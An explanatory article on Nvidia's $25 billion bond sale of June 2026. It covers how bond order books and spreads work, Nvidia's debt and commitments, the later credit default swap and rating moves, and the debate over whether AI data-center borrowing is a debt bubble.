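# Nvidia's June 2026 bond sale and the debate over an AI debt bubble

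## How a corporate bond sale works, and what a debt bubble would be

On June 15, 2026, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to run AI models, sold $25 billion of bonds. It was the company's first bond sale since 2021, and investors' orders peaked at about $85 billion. The sale was part of a much larger wave of borrowing to pay for AI data centers, and financial writers began to argue over whether that borrowing had become a debt bubble. Following the argument requires knowing how companies borrow from investors and what strong demand for a bond can and cannot prove.

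### Bonds, spreads and ratings

A bond is a loan divided into pieces that investors can trade. The borrower promises to pay a fixed amount each year, the coupon, and to return the sum borrowed, the principal, on a set date, the maturity. A $1,000 bond with a 5% coupon and ten years to maturity pays $50 a year and then $1,000 at the end. The bond's price can change while its coupon stays fixed. If nervous holders sell and the price drops to $950, a new buyer still collects $50 a year and $1,000 at maturity, a return of about 5.7% a year on the $950. This return is called the yield, and it rises when the bond's price falls.

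Lenders compare the yield on a company's bonds with the yield on US Treasury bonds of similar maturity, which they consider almost free of default risk. The difference is called the spread, and traders measure it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If a ten-year Treasury bond yields 4.5% and a company's ten-year bond yields 5.5%, the spread is 100 basis points. On $10 billion of debt, each basis point adds $1 million a year to the borrower's interest bill.

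Rating agencies grade borrowers by how likely they are to pay their debts. Ratings of BBB- and above (Baa3 on the scale used by Moody's, one of the agencies) are investment grade, and anything lower is junk. Many insurers and funds have rules that restrict or forbid junk. Defaults on investment-grade bonds are rare. *Raising Bond Capital in Segmented Markets* (Siani, 2022) cites figures from the agency S&P, going back to 1981, in which the yearly default rate on these bonds peaked at 0.42%, in 2002 and again in 2008.

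Two other common gauges are the price of credit default swaps and gross leverage. A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults, and its price rises when investors want more protection. Gross leverage is total debt divided by yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, so a company with $30 billion of debt and $10 billion of such earnings has gross leverage of three.

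### The day of the sale

A company that wants to sell bonds hires banks to advise it on the yield, size and maturity, and on whether to split the sale into several parts (Interactive Brokers, *Primary Market*). In the United States, an investment-grade sale then usually takes one day. *Demand Elasticity in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds* (Hotchkiss, Wang and Zhao, 2026) examines the day of sale for 2,955 investment-grade bonds sold between October 2019 and December 2023.

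In the morning the banks announce the bond and a first spread, which they set higher than they expect the final one to be. The first spread averaged 159 basis points. Over the next few hours fund managers and insurers send in orders. The total of these orders is the order book, and its highest point, called "peak orders", averaged $3.4 billion. That is a cover ratio (orders divided by the amount sold) of 4.4. Once they have the orders, the banks cut the spread, on average to 134 basis points. Some investors then withdraw or shrink their orders because the yield is lower, and the average book lost 18.6% between its peak and the close. The company may also borrow more than it announced. Finally the banks allot the bonds, giving most investors less than they asked for, and trading begins.

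So a headline that a bond drew four times its size in orders describes a fairly ordinary day.

Banks want that surplus because it reduces the risk that the sale fails for lack of buyers, lets them choose buyers who will keep the bonds, and protects the price in the first days of trading. Siani found that on average 20% of the first buyers resell within days. To attract the extra demand, the borrower pays a slightly higher yield than the market would have accepted. Siani compared yields at issue with yields in trading up to the end of the following day and estimated the average excess at 8 basis points. It rose to 30 during the COVID-19 crisis and to 55 during the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

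A related measure is the new-issue concession, the extra yield a borrower pays on a new bond compared with its own bonds already trading. A company can still fill an order book when investors are becoming less willing to lend to it if it offers a large enough concession, so the size of the order book is more informative alongside the concession.

### Why orders can overstate demand

Investors can profit from a new bond that is priced slightly low, so somebody has to decide who gets it. Nikolova, Wang and Wu (2018), in *Institutional Allocations in the Primary Market for Corporate Bonds*, used insurers' transactions from 2002 to 2014 to estimate that allotments had earned investors $41 billion in first-day profits, with more going to those who had traded more with the banks running the sale. Investors who expect to receive less than they order have a reason to order more than they want.

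*Pre-sounding, bookbuilding and allocations* (2018), from the European market handbook of the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, gives three reasons an investor may inflate an order. It may expect the banks to cut the order back, it may have guessed too high because it had no time to check how much its various funds need, or it may plan to resell part of its allotment at once for a quick profit. *I like big books and I cannot lie*, an opinion piece in the trade magazine GlobalCapital, puts the first reason crudely, saying that an investor who receives only 5% of an order will order twenty times what it wants. American buyers have had cause to think this way, since Barclays found competition for US corporate bonds at its highest on record, according to Bloomberg's *US Corporate Bond Market Is Most Competitive Ever, Barclays Says* (2026).

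In a hypothetical $10 billion bond sale, investors want exactly $10 billion of the bonds in total, but each expects to receive a third of its order and so asks for three times what it wants. The order book reaches $30 billion, the banks fill a third of each order, and every investor gets the amount it wanted. Newspapers report a cover ratio of three, although there was no demand beyond the bonds on sale. If the investors had expected to receive a quarter, the order book would have reached $40 billion with the same real demand. Another $10 billion sale, in which investors ordered only what they wanted and orders totaled $20 billion, would have a lower cover ratio but twice the real demand.

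If the company treats the $30 billion of orders as genuine demand, it may sell too many bonds or cut the spread too far. Suppose it raises the sale to $15 billion. Each investor now receives half its order, together they hold $5 billion more than they wanted, and their selling pushes the price down. If the company instead keeps the sale at $10 billion but cuts the spread, a fifth of the orders might leave. The book would still show $24 billion, but genuine demand would be only $8 billion. ICMA warns that an inflated book can mislead a borrower into setting a yield too low for the market to absorb the bonds.

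There are some checks on inflated orders. Banks "scrub" the book before they allot bonds, reducing or rejecting orders that look too large for the investor. In the euro market, investors can change their orders until the book closes. After that, according to *Orderbook demand for corporate bonds* (Krebbers, Marshall and colleagues, 2022), an investor who backs out breaches a contract and risks exclusion from later sales. European law has also prohibited inflated orders since 2016, though GlobalCapital doubts that the ban has changed much. Banks could discourage inflated orders by filling every order in full, but the unwanted bonds would then flood the market and the borrower would blame the banks. Krebbers and colleagues note that US banks usually share order-book figures only by word of mouth. Outsiders therefore have little evidence to check, and a published figure for a US sale probably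 started as something a banker told somebody.

A large order book can be misleading. GlobalCapital's *Order inflation takes blame for Aramco bond slide* recounts that orders for a $12 billion bond from Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, reached $100 billion at one point in 2019, but the bonds then fell below their issue price. Borrowers in distress can also attract large order books. In April 2020 the American retailer Nordstrom, with every store shut by the pandemic, sought $600 million and drew $6 billion of orders. It had to offer 8.75%, its highest bond yield since before the 2008 crisis, and Siani reports that short-term investors took 40% of the bonds, double their usual share. Nordstrom's cover ratio of ten mostly reflected the generous yield. Hotchkiss and colleagues found that cover ratios were exceptionally high across the market during the COVID-19 crisis. They attribute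 this to banks wanting more surplus orders because they feared that a few dropped orders would hurt the price.

Trading after the sale is probably better evidence than the order book. *AI债务狂潮遭遇“消化不良”，华尔街开始重新审视科技巨头发债热潮*, an article by 李 on a Chinese financial news site, cites Bloomberg data showing that spreads on about two thirds of new US investment-grade bonds normally narrow within days. It also describes a $12.5 billion financing that the asset manager BlackRock arranged for a Meta data center. The banks steered the bonds toward pension funds and insurers and away from quick resellers. The cover ratio was below the market average, but the spread still narrowed soon afterward, though BlackRock had to pay a larger concession to get those buyers.

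### Why AI companies borrow

The large cloud companies, known in the industry as hyperscalers, are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, and some sources add Oracle. For years they could pay for their data centers out of what their businesses earned. That has become much harder because their capital expenditure, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, has caught up with the cash their operations bring in. Axios' *AI debt boom ramps up with Nvidia bond sale* (2026) quotes a June 2026 Goldman Sachs note in which consensus estimates put the hyperscalers' capital expenditure for the year at $770 billion, equal to 100% of their cash from operations.

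Free cash flow is the operating cash flow left after capital expenditure, so a company that spends 100% of its operating cash flow on capital expenditure has none. It then has to pay for dividends, share buybacks, maturing debts and any further growth in building from savings, or by borrowing or selling new shares. Nvidia is an exception because it sells the chips and leaves most of the building to its customers. Axios puts its projected capital expenditure for the fiscal year at just $7.95 billion.

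It is normal for a company to borrow to build something that will earn money for years. But chips go out of date within several years, while some of the bonds run for decades, so to repay those bonds the borrower has to count on income from equipment it has not yet bought.

### What would make it a debt bubble

A debt bubble is lending on terms that make sense only if expected revenue arrives, when that expectation is too high and a correction would cause widespread losses. The everyday use of "bubble" is broader and includes stock-price bubbles, which can burst without a single missed debt payment. If a company's shares halve, its shareholders are poorer, but the company owes them nothing and its bondholders still collect their coupons. Heavy borrowing alone does not make a debt bubble either. Electric utilities borrow heavily for decades and repay, while many of the telecom companies that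 borrowed to build networks in the late 1990s did not.

Nobody can tell in advance that an expectation is too high, but investors can ask whether any borrower can repay from cash it already earns, whether its lenders charge enough interest for the risk, and who else would lose money if AI revenue fell short.

*The Financial Instability Hypothesis* (1992), by the American economist Hyman Minsky, classifies borrowers by how they can meet their debt payments. Imagine a company that owes $500 million in interest this year and must also repay $1 billion of principal. If its operations bring in $2 billion, it can pay both from income, and Minsky calls it a hedge borrower. If they bring in $700 million, it is a speculative borrower, able to pay the interest but needing a new loan to repay the principal. If they bring in $300 million, it must borrow more or sell assets just to pay the interest. Minsky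 calls this Ponzi finance, after the swindler who paid old investors with new investors' money, although the borrower need not be dishonest.

The labels need to be applied with care, because many sound companies refinance out of habit when they could have repaid, and a young company that builds ahead of its revenue may spend years in the Ponzi group and still repay everyone. A company's label also depends on which cash one counts. A cloud company whose operating cash flow is far larger than its interest bill is a hedge borrower if it is free to stop building. If competition or signed contracts force it to keep building, free cash flow is the fairer measure, and by that measure it may already depend on lenders.

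One way to judge whether lenders charge enough is to compare the spread with losses from past defaults. If lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, the average spread of 134 basis points in the sample of Hotchkiss and colleagues would cover the losses from a default rate of about 2.2% a year. That is about five times the rate in the worst year of the S&P record that Siani cites. The margin is smaller than this suggests, because part of any spread compensates lenders for the difficulty of selling a bond in a bad market. The S&P record may also understate the risk of lending to AI companies, because it averages over many industries, whereas AI borrowers all depend on the same hoped-for revenue and could get into trouble together.

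A safe borrower can still have to pay more. *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that portfolio managers told Reuters in September 2026 they did not fear default by the hyperscalers. They were still demanding generous concessions because the volume of borrowing was so large and so hard to predict. A risky borrower can also find lenders who charge it very little.

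The spread of losses is the hardest of the three to trace because much of the exposure does not appear in reported debt. An off-balance-sheet commitment is a lease, guarantee or purchase promise that binds a company without counting as debt in its accounts. In circular financing, a supplier invests in, lends to or guarantees a customer that then buys its products. If the customer fails, the supplier loses both a buyer and an investment.

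Minsky's theory gives a reason to expect such losses to spread. In his simplest model, companies' total profits equal their total investment, so one company's ability to pay its debts depends on others continuing to invest. He argued that long periods of prosperity shift an economy from hedge borrowers toward speculative and Ponzi borrowers, as bankers look for new kinds of debt to sell. When borrowers then run short of cash, they sell assets to make their payments, and if many sell at once, the value of those assets is likely to collapse.

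## Nvidia's $25 billion sale of June 15, 2026

Nvidia gave investors little notice of the sale. According to the Reuters report *Nvidia to raise $25 billion in first corporate bond sale* (Azhar, Bautzer and Kachwala, 2026), the company first sought $20 billion and raised the amount after seeing the orders. Goldman Sachs, J.P. Morgan and Morgan Stanley ran the sale, which Nvidia completed on June 18, as its *Form 8-K* (2026) records. Nvidia raised the $25 billion through seven bonds and set out their terms in its *Pricing Term Sheet* (2026). The last column and bottom row of the table are calculated from those terms.

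| Maturity (June 15) | Amount ($ billion) | Coupon | Yield | Spread (basis points) | Interest per year ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 3.5 | 4.250% | 4.273% | 20 | 149 |
| 2029 | 3.5 | 4.350% | 4.367% | 25 | 152 |
| 2031 | 4.0 | 4.500% | 4.543% | 35 | 180 |
| 2033 | 3.5 | 4.750% | 4.776% | 45 | 166 |
| 2036 | 4.0 | 4.950% | 4.973% | 50 | 198 |
| 2046 | 3.0 | 5.550% | 5.581% | 60 | 167 |
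| 2056 | 3.5 | 5.625% | 5.628% | 65 | 197 |
| Total or weighted average | 25.0 | 4.83% | 4.86% | 42.5 | 1,209 |

Nvidia sold the bonds slightly below face value. After that discount and the banks' fees it received $24.92 billion.

Moody's rated the bonds Aa1, its second-highest grade, with a positive outlook, meaning it was considering an upgrade over the following year or two. S&P rated them AA, its third-highest grade, with a stable outlook.

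The average spread of 42.5 basis points is about a third of the 134 that Hotchkiss and colleagues found for investment-grade bonds generally. Nvidia pays about $106 million a year more in interest than the US government would on the same loans. If bondholders recovered 40 cents on the dollar after a default, this spread would cover a default rate of about 0.7% a year. That is higher than the default rate for all investment-grade borrowers in the worst year of the S&P record, and Nvidia's ratings are near the top of that group, so the buyers seem to have charged enough for the risk of default.

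Bondholders have less protection against milder bad news. If investors demanded an extra 40 basis points of yield, the price of the ten-year bond would fall by about 3% and that of the 30-year bond by more than 5%. Only holders who sold before maturity would take that loss.

### What the debt costs Nvidia

The coupons add up to $1.21 billion a year, about 1% of the roughly $119 billion in free cash flow that Nvidia generated over the four quarters before the sale.

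The sale roughly quadrupled Nvidia's debt, from $8.5 billion in January to $33.4 billion on July 26, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2026). The older bonds carry low coupons, and interest on all its bonds comes to about $1.45 billion a year. Operating income in the quarter to July 26 was $63.7 billion. Nvidia's gross debt is about 0.13 times its operating income at that annual pace. Seven weeks of operating income, before tax, would repay all its bonds, which makes Nvidia a hedge borrower in Minsky's terms by a wide margin.

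News reports put Nvidia's cash before the sale at either $13 billion or $50 billion, and both figures are correct. On April 26, Nvidia held $13.2 billion of cash and cash equivalents (bank deposits and securities that mature within about three months), which is the figure Reuters used. It also held $37.1 billion of marketable debt securities, which are bonds it can sell quickly, for a total of $50.3 billion (Nvidia, 2026). The total is a better guide to whether Nvidia could repay a loan.

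By July 26 the total had grown to $56.6 billion. Of that, $45.3 billion was in US Treasury securities, so Nvidia was lending the government nearly twice as much as it had borrowed in the June bond sale.

### Why a company with $50 billion borrows

In the term sheet, Nvidia gives the use of proceeds as "general corporate purposes, including the repayment and refinancing of outstanding notes". This is the only reason for the sale backed by a company document, and "general corporate purposes" could cover almost any use of the money.

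Repaying old debt explains very little of the $25 billion. Nvidia had just $1 billion of bonds coming due in 2026, and the next did not mature until 2028. It had no reason to repay the others early, because it had borrowed when interest rates were much lower. Its older bonds due in 2028 and 2031 have coupons of 1.55% and 2.00%, against 4.25% and 4.50% on the new bonds that mature in the same years. Even if Nvidia eventually replaced all its old debt, that would account for only a third of the sale.

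One of Reuters' unnamed sources said the main reason was instead to establish a liquid benchmark for Nvidia's cost of credit. A company with a few small, rarely traded bonds has no clear market price for its debt. If it has large bonds at many maturities, anyone can look up what lenders charge it to borrow for two, ten or thirty years. The design of the sale fits this account. Nvidia's seven maturities match those at which the US Treasury regularly sells notes and bonds, and each part is between $3 billion and $4 billion, whereas none of Nvidia's older bonds is larger than $2 billion.

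A benchmark is useful mainly to a company that expects to borrow again or to guarantee other people's borrowing. In August, Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a data center that OpenAI will rent. A visible price for Nvidia's credit would help lenders value such a guarantee, though it is only a guess that Nvidia had this in mind in June.

In the same Reuters report, a source said that Nvidia stopped at $25 billion to keep its spreads low and to set itself apart from the hyperscalers, which were borrowing to build. The explanation is plausible, since the orders would have supported a larger sale at a higher yield, but this source is also unnamed.

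According to Robert Schiffman, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, cheap long-term debt lowers Nvidia's average cost of capital and helps pay for its AI investments without endangering its AA rating (Euronews, 2026). The cost of capital is the blended return that a company must offer its lenders and shareholders, and lenders usually accept a lower return than shareholders. The timing was also good, because a framework deal between the United States and Iran had calmed credit markets and investment-grade spreads were at their narrowest since early February.

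Nvidia borrowed cheaply in the sense that it paid a small spread over Treasury yields. Its ten-year bond from 2026 has a coupon of 4.95%, compared with 2.00% for the one from 2021, but nearly all of the difference comes from the rise in Treasury yields.

The last explanation is that Nvidia wanted room for investments and payouts to shareholders. In May, less than four weeks before the sale, Nvidia (2026) announced a further $80 billion of share buybacks and raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent a share to 25 cents. The dividend now costs about $24 billion a year, twenty times the interest on the June bonds and almost as much as the sale raised. Nvidia also spent $42.4 billion on stakes in other companies in the six months to July 26, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Meanwhile, the amount customers owed it for chips already delivered rose by $24.6 billion.

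Between late April and late July, Nvidia's cash and marketable debt securities grew by only $6.3 billion, although the bond sale had brought in $24.9 billion. If Nvidia had spent the same amounts without selling bonds, the total would have dropped to about $31.7 billion. That would still have been far more than it owed, so it did not need the bonds to stay solvent. But they let it keep buying shares and stakes without running down its reserves. Nvidia has not said this was its purpose, and cash from a bond sale cannot be traced to one use, but this explanation fits the accounts much better than refinancing does.

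### The $85 billion of orders

Orders peaked at $85 billion, according to a single source whom Reuters describes as familiar with the matter. Dividing that peak by the $25 billion sold gives a cover ratio of 3.4, below the average of 4.4 in the study by Hotchkiss and colleagues. Against the $20 billion that Nvidia first wanted, the ratio would have been 4.25, which is about average. The sale was therefore not unusually popular for its size.

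The absolute amount is more impressive, at about $12 billion of orders for each of the seven bonds, compared with $3.4 billion for the average bond in that study. But the peak overstates the final orders. If Nvidia's book shrank by the usual 18.6%, about $69 billion of orders remained, or 2.8 times the amount sold, and some of those were probably inflated.

Several things besides confidence in AI would have attracted buyers. Nvidia had not sold bonds for five years and had only $8.5 billion outstanding, so funds that wanted its debt had few chances to buy it. Few companies have credit ratings as high, and the credit market was strong that week. Azhar and colleagues add that demand came mainly from the United States.

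The price is stronger evidence of investors' confidence in Nvidia than the orders are. Investors lent $25 billion on a day's notice at an average of 42.5 basis points over Treasuries, so they regarded Nvidia as a very safe borrower in June.

They could think so without being optimistic about AI revenue, because Nvidia could pay them out of a small part of its current earnings. If Nvidia's revenue fell by 80% from its level in the quarter to July 26, to about $19 billion a quarter, while its gross margin stayed at 75% and its operating expenses did not change, it would still earn about $6 billion a quarter before interest and tax. Its quarterly interest bill is less than $0.4 billion. Even an investor who thought the AI boom was about to collapse could have bought the two-year bond with little worry about being repaid.

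This example understates the risk to Nvidia's bondholders because it leaves out the company's commitments to suppliers. As of July 26, Nvidia had promised them $279 billion to secure parts for future chips, mainly memory and manufacturing capacity, up from $119 billion three months earlier. None of this counts as debt, but it is more than eight times the debt that Nvidia reports, and $92 billion of it falls due by January 2027. Nvidia can cancel or postpone some of these purchases before it places firm orders. But if demand fell suddenly, it would still have to pay for a large quantity of parts it could not use, which is a more serious danger to bondholders than the interest bill. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of a company filing, puts the commitments at $390 billion in November.

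### Results and payouts since June

Nvidia's income has grown quickly since the sale. Revenue was $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 26 and $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 25, each about double the same quarter a year earlier. In November Nvidia reported operating income of $77.5 billion for the later quarter and net income of $65.3 billion, nearly twice the debt it had in July. Revenue for the first nine months of the fiscal year was $293.6 billion, compared with the $215.9 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported for the whole previous fiscal year.

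Nvidia's revenue forecast for the next quarter is about $130 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is growth of 12%, but the quarter has fourteen weeks instead of the usual thirteen, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%, after rising 20% the quarter before. Companies often forecast cautiously, so the slowdown may not mean much yet.

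Nvidia's payouts to shareholders have also grown. It returned about $26.0 billion in the quarter to July 26, slightly more than the bond sale had raised, and $28.1 billion in the next quarter. In September the board approved another $150 billion of buybacks, which left $227.3 billion available at the end of the October quarter. A company in trouble can stop buybacks at once, but until it does, they use up cash that would otherwise protect lenders.

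### Default swaps and ratings

Lenders became more nervous over the same months. On July 27, the price of Nvidia's five-year credit default swaps, which protect against a default, rose by about 14 basis points during the day to a high of about 82. This was the largest rise within a day since active trading in the contracts began in November 2025, according to ICE Data Services figures in *英伟达五年期CDS创纪录狂飙，AI循环融资担忧彻底引爆？* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

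At 82 basis points, insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt costs $82,000 a year. Six weeks earlier, buyers of the five-year bond had accepted a spread of 35 basis points. The comparison is rough, because people who own no Nvidia bonds can buy the swaps, and some of them may just want protection against a slump in AI. Still, it suggests that the June buyers accepted a lower spread than the market would have offered Nvidia in late July. Assuming the same 40-cent recovery, 82 basis points would cover a default rate of about 1.4% a year, which is still low.

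龙's *英伟达CDS创纪录飙升，甲骨文遭降级* traces the jump in Nvidia's credit default swaps to reports that Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for an OpenAI data center, along with financing for $350 billion of chip purchases. The June bonds had not caused the alarm. The guarantee Nvidia signed in August was less than half the reported size. Part of the jump was not specific to Nvidia, since swaps on Oracle, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all reached new highs within the same few days.

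The nervousness lasted into the autumn. By late September the cost of protection against an Nvidia default had doubled since the start of the year, and Nvidia had become one of the most heavily traded names in the US credit default swap market. Traders exchanged $6.9 billion of protection in six months, equal to about a fifth of Nvidia's debt. 第一财经's *英伟达成美国信用违约互换最活跃标的之一 对冲需求飙升* (2026) attributes the higher cost to Nvidia's borrowing and its run of infrastructure deals.

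In July, Sal Naro, chief investment officer of Coherence Credit Strategies, warned that opaque deals of this kind could lead to downgrades. The rating agencies acted in November, but they cited concerns about how the company was run. Nvidia's board had removed Jensen Huang, the founder and chief executive, then voted to bring him back less than a week after saying it would not. *两大信用评级机构最新发声！英伟达标普信用评级或90天内下调* (郑, 2026) reports that Moody's cut its outlook from positive to stable on November 19 and kept the rating at Aa1. On November 25, S&P put its AA rating on watch for a downgrade within 90 days, citing doubts about the board's independence, the lack of a succession plan and possible breaches of export controls.

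S&P expects any cut to Nvidia's rating to be a single step, according to trend's *S&P droht Nvidia nach Führungswirren mit Herabstufung* (2026). That would lower the rating to AA-, six steps above the lowest investment grade. S&P assumes that no investigation or new revelation will damage the company's reputation or business.

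## How 24/7 Wall St., ZeroHedge and The Motley Fool read the sale

Writers for American investing websites took up the sale at once and reached four different conclusions.

ZeroHedge, a financial blog whose writers share a pseudonym and usually expect the worst, published first, on June 15, before Nvidia had priced the bonds. Much of its evidence had already appeared in a longer ZeroHedge article. *Goldman* (Langer, 2026), published on June 13 in the Danish newsletter Økonomisk Ugebrev, reprinted that article and labeled it Goldman Sachs analysis. ZeroHedge said that AI-linked borrowers had issued $236 billion of debt by May 31, up 357% from a year earlier, and that the gross leverage of the large cloud companies (here including Oracle) had doubled from 0.9 to 1.8. It also said that the same few companies were tied together by contracts, so trouble at one could spread to the rest. It concluded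 that AI debt was a still-growing bubble.

In *Nvidia Joins the Debt-Fueled Infrastructure Race*, published by 24/7 Wall St. on June 19, Duprey (2026) wrote that Nvidia's own debt was safe because the company held about $50 billion and generated $119 billion of free cash flow a year. He saw the danger in its customers, who were spending more than $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and borrowing part of it. He warned that if AI demand grew too slowly, those debts would become hard to carry and Nvidia would lose chip sales.

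A day later, Sparks (2026) compared the borrowers in *Nvidia, Oracle, and Now SpaceX Are Borrowing Billions Amid the AI Boom*, written for The Motley Fool, a company that sells stock recommendations. Sparks wrote that Nvidia, Amazon and Alphabet could cover their debts from the cash they generated, while Oracle looked stretched and SpaceX was the most extreme case because it was losing billions. Because the biggest borrowers were profitable, Sparks did not see the borrowing trend as a warning sign on its own.

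In July, Reuben Gregg Brewer, also of The Motley Fool, wrote on Nasdaq.com that this was "most likely" a bubble. He placed it late in the euphoria stage, the third of five in a well-known model of how bubbles grow and collapse.

### Who can repay

None of the four disputes that Nvidia can pay its debts, although some of the figures behind that judgment were out of date. Duprey called the sale "planned" four days after Nvidia priced it and a day after the company completed it. TechRepublic's *Nvidia Eyes $20B Debt Sale as AI Cash Flow Soars* also began as a preview, but the site later added the final amount. Duprey's figure of $7.47 billion for Nvidia's long-term debt left out the new bonds, which raised it to about $32 billion. His conclusion still holds with the higher figure, but by treating the sale as a plan he missed the best evidence for his view, the low spread that lenders had just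 accepted.

Sparks compared the $25 billion with Nvidia's net income of nearly $43 billion in the quarter to January 25. Nvidia had already published results for a later, better quarter, so the comparison, if anything, understated Nvidia's earnings.

His argument about the order book was weaker. He noted that investors had ordered over three times what Nvidia was selling, but the average for investment-grade bonds is higher. Sparks had also written about the sale on June 17, in The Motley Fool's *Nvidia Just Raised $25 Billion in Debt*. According to a summary of that article, demand for bonds maturing as late as 2056 signaled confidence in sustained AI demand. A 30-year lender does need more faith in Nvidia than a two-year lender, because Nvidia can't count on this year's profits to repay a bond in 2056. Still, the 2056 bonds made up only $3.5 billion of the sale, and their buyers may have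 been betting that Nvidia would outlast an AI slump.

Sparks applied similar reasoning to Amazon and Alphabet, whose businesses generate enough cash to cover the interest on their debt comfortably. That is an easy test, because a company can pass it and still spend more cash than it brings in. For example, a cloud company that took in $150 billion from its operations, paid $5 billion of interest and spent $160 billion on data centers could cover its interest thirty times over but would still be $15 billion short. In the spring, Morgan Stanley forecast that Amazon and Meta would have flat or negative free cash flow in 2026, with only Alphabet and Microsoft solidly positive, according to the article that Langer reprinted.

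At the end of his article, Sparks advised investors to watch the "cash-burners" because they need the money. By that standard, Amazon belongs closer to the middle of his ranking than to the top. It could stop building and have plenty of cash left, whereas SpaceX was losing money on its existing business. Sparks did not ask whether Amazon is really free to stop.

### ZeroHedge's leverage figure

The $236 billion figure, a Morgan Stanley estimate, is sound. Reuters' *Global AI debt issuance to top $500 billion in 2026* (2026) gave the same total on June 10, along with the bank's forecast of nearly $570 billion for the full year. The 357% rise is less alarming than it looks because issuance in the same months of 2025 was only about $52 billion.

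The claim that gross leverage doubled is harder to accept. ZeroHedge took it from a Morgan Stanley chart without explaining what counted as debt or how the bank had combined five very different companies. If the figure is the five companies' combined gross leverage in the usual sense, it does not fit their known borrowing.

Estimates from PIMCO, one of the world's largest bond managers, allow a rough check. In an analysis that Advisor Perspectives (2026) republished on May 26, PIMCO put the five largest hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2026 at nearly $690 billion, or 94% of their cash from operations. That implies operating cash flow of about $734 billion. Earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization are usually about as large or larger, so for leverage to rise by 0.9, the companies would have had to add more than $650 billion of debt. Even if their earnings over the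 past year were a quarter lower, they would have needed about $500 billion.

They sold far fewer bonds than that. ZeroHedge itself gives $159 billion for the five companies in the first five months of 2026, and PIMCO counted less than $136 billion for all of 2025, though it included only bonds eligible for the main indexes. So the leverage figure probably includes leases or other obligations, or is an average weighted heavily toward Oracle, the most indebted of them. A study by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, cited by Fortune (2026), found $1.35 trillion of debt on the books of US technology giants. That is 1.8 times $734 billion, which suggests the figure uses a broad definition of debt, but the match may be a coincidence, as Nikkei may have counted different companies.

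Montgomery repeated the number for Australian investors in *Watching hyperscaler debt*, again without defining it, and presented the doubling as a sign that the risk had significantly increased.

Other measures make the same companies look almost free of debt. Barchart's *AI Hyperscalers Are Taking on Debt*, whose author owned shares in Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, cites two that subtract a company's cash from its debt. Advisor Perspectives' *Hidden Debt* (2026), an August reply to worries about the cloud companies, instead adds obligations that do not appear on the balance sheet.

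| Measure | Companies | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross leverage, not defined | Five, with Oracle | 1.8 | Morgan Stanley, in Langer |
| Debt minus cash, divided by yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization | Four, without Oracle | 0.04 | PIMCO, in Barchart |
| Debt and leases minus cash, divided by shareholders' equity | Five, with Oracle | Below 0.1 | Daily Chartbook, in Barchart |
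| Debt and off-balance-sheet obligations, divided by shareholders' equity | Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft | About 1.0 each | Advisor Perspectives |

Shareholders' equity is what a company owns minus what it owes. A company with $100 billion of debt and $95 billion of cash has a lot of debt by the first measure and hardly any by the second, which subtracts cash. Subtracting the cash is reasonable if the company will keep it. But the cloud companies are spending theirs, and PIMCO notes that their cash and other liquid assets had fallen considerably in recent quarters. So although the low ratios accurately show where the companies started, they are a poor guide to where the companies will be in two years.

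### The $1.8 trillion of promises

ZeroHedge's longer article gave more space to purchase and lease commitments than to bonds. The five cloud companies and Nvidia had agreed to buy about $982 billion of goods and services, and the cloud companies had signed leases worth about $822 billion that had not yet begun. These total $1.8 trillion, and accounting rules keep most such commitments off the balance sheet until the goods arrive or the lease starts.

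Adding this sum to the companies' debts would exaggerate what they owe. A company that leases a data center gets the use of the building in return. The $822 billion also counts future rent at face value. A lease costing $10 billion a year for 15 years counts as $150 billion, although at a 5% interest rate those payments are worth about $104 billion today. The purchase commitments can also count the same demand twice, once when a cloud company promises to buy Nvidia's chips and again when Nvidia promises to buy the memory that goes into them.

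Fortune cites lower estimates of $1.65 trillion from Nikkei's study and $1.2 trillion from Moody's. Even the Moody's figure is more than a year and a half of the cloud companies' operating cash flow. The promises are also growing quickly. PIMCO reported in May that leases not yet begun had risen to $822 billion from $675 billion at the end of February.

In its August reply, Advisor Perspectives objected that such obligations were already in the price, because bond investors look up a company's commitments and demand a higher yield if these worry them. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls the debt hidden, since companies disclose much of it in the notes to their accounts. It is weaker where the notes are vague. Meta, for example, declined to say how much of its $238 billion of commitments was for cloud capacity. Prices also cannot reflect deals that investors have not heard about, as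 the July jump in Nvidia's credit default swaps illustrates. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia's $750bn AI deals push its credit default swaps to record*, reports that Jensen Huang called the criticism of circular financing "ridiculous".

ZeroHedge made a plainer mistake when it asked how companies would pay for the $1.4 trillion of capital expenditure in a Goldman Sachs forecast for 2027. Goldman had reached that number by adding up the money available from the companies' own cash flow and from what the investment-grade bond market could absorb. It was an upper limit on spending in an extreme case. Goldman's main estimate was about $1.1 trillion, and the average forecast among analysts was $920 billion.

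### How much demand would be enough

Duprey's argument depends on AI demand growing fast enough to "justify" the spending, but he never says how fast that is. His spending figure for 2026, $750 billion, is reasonable. FactSet (2026) expected more than $690 billion from the five companies including Oracle, and the analysts' forecasts that Goldman cited in the article Langer reprinted imply about $754 billion. His $870 billion for 2027 matches PIMCO's figure. He also writes that free cash flow can no longer pay for the buildout, but he must mean cash from operations.

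His condition can be put in numbers. If data centers and their chips last eight years on average and investors want a return of 10% a year, spending $750 billion would have to bring in about $140 billion a year for eight years, after electricity, staff and other running costs. Another $870 billion in 2027 would require a further $163 billion a year. Together, the two years of building would have to bring in roughly $300 billion a year, though part of the spending replaces old equipment and supports income the companies already have.

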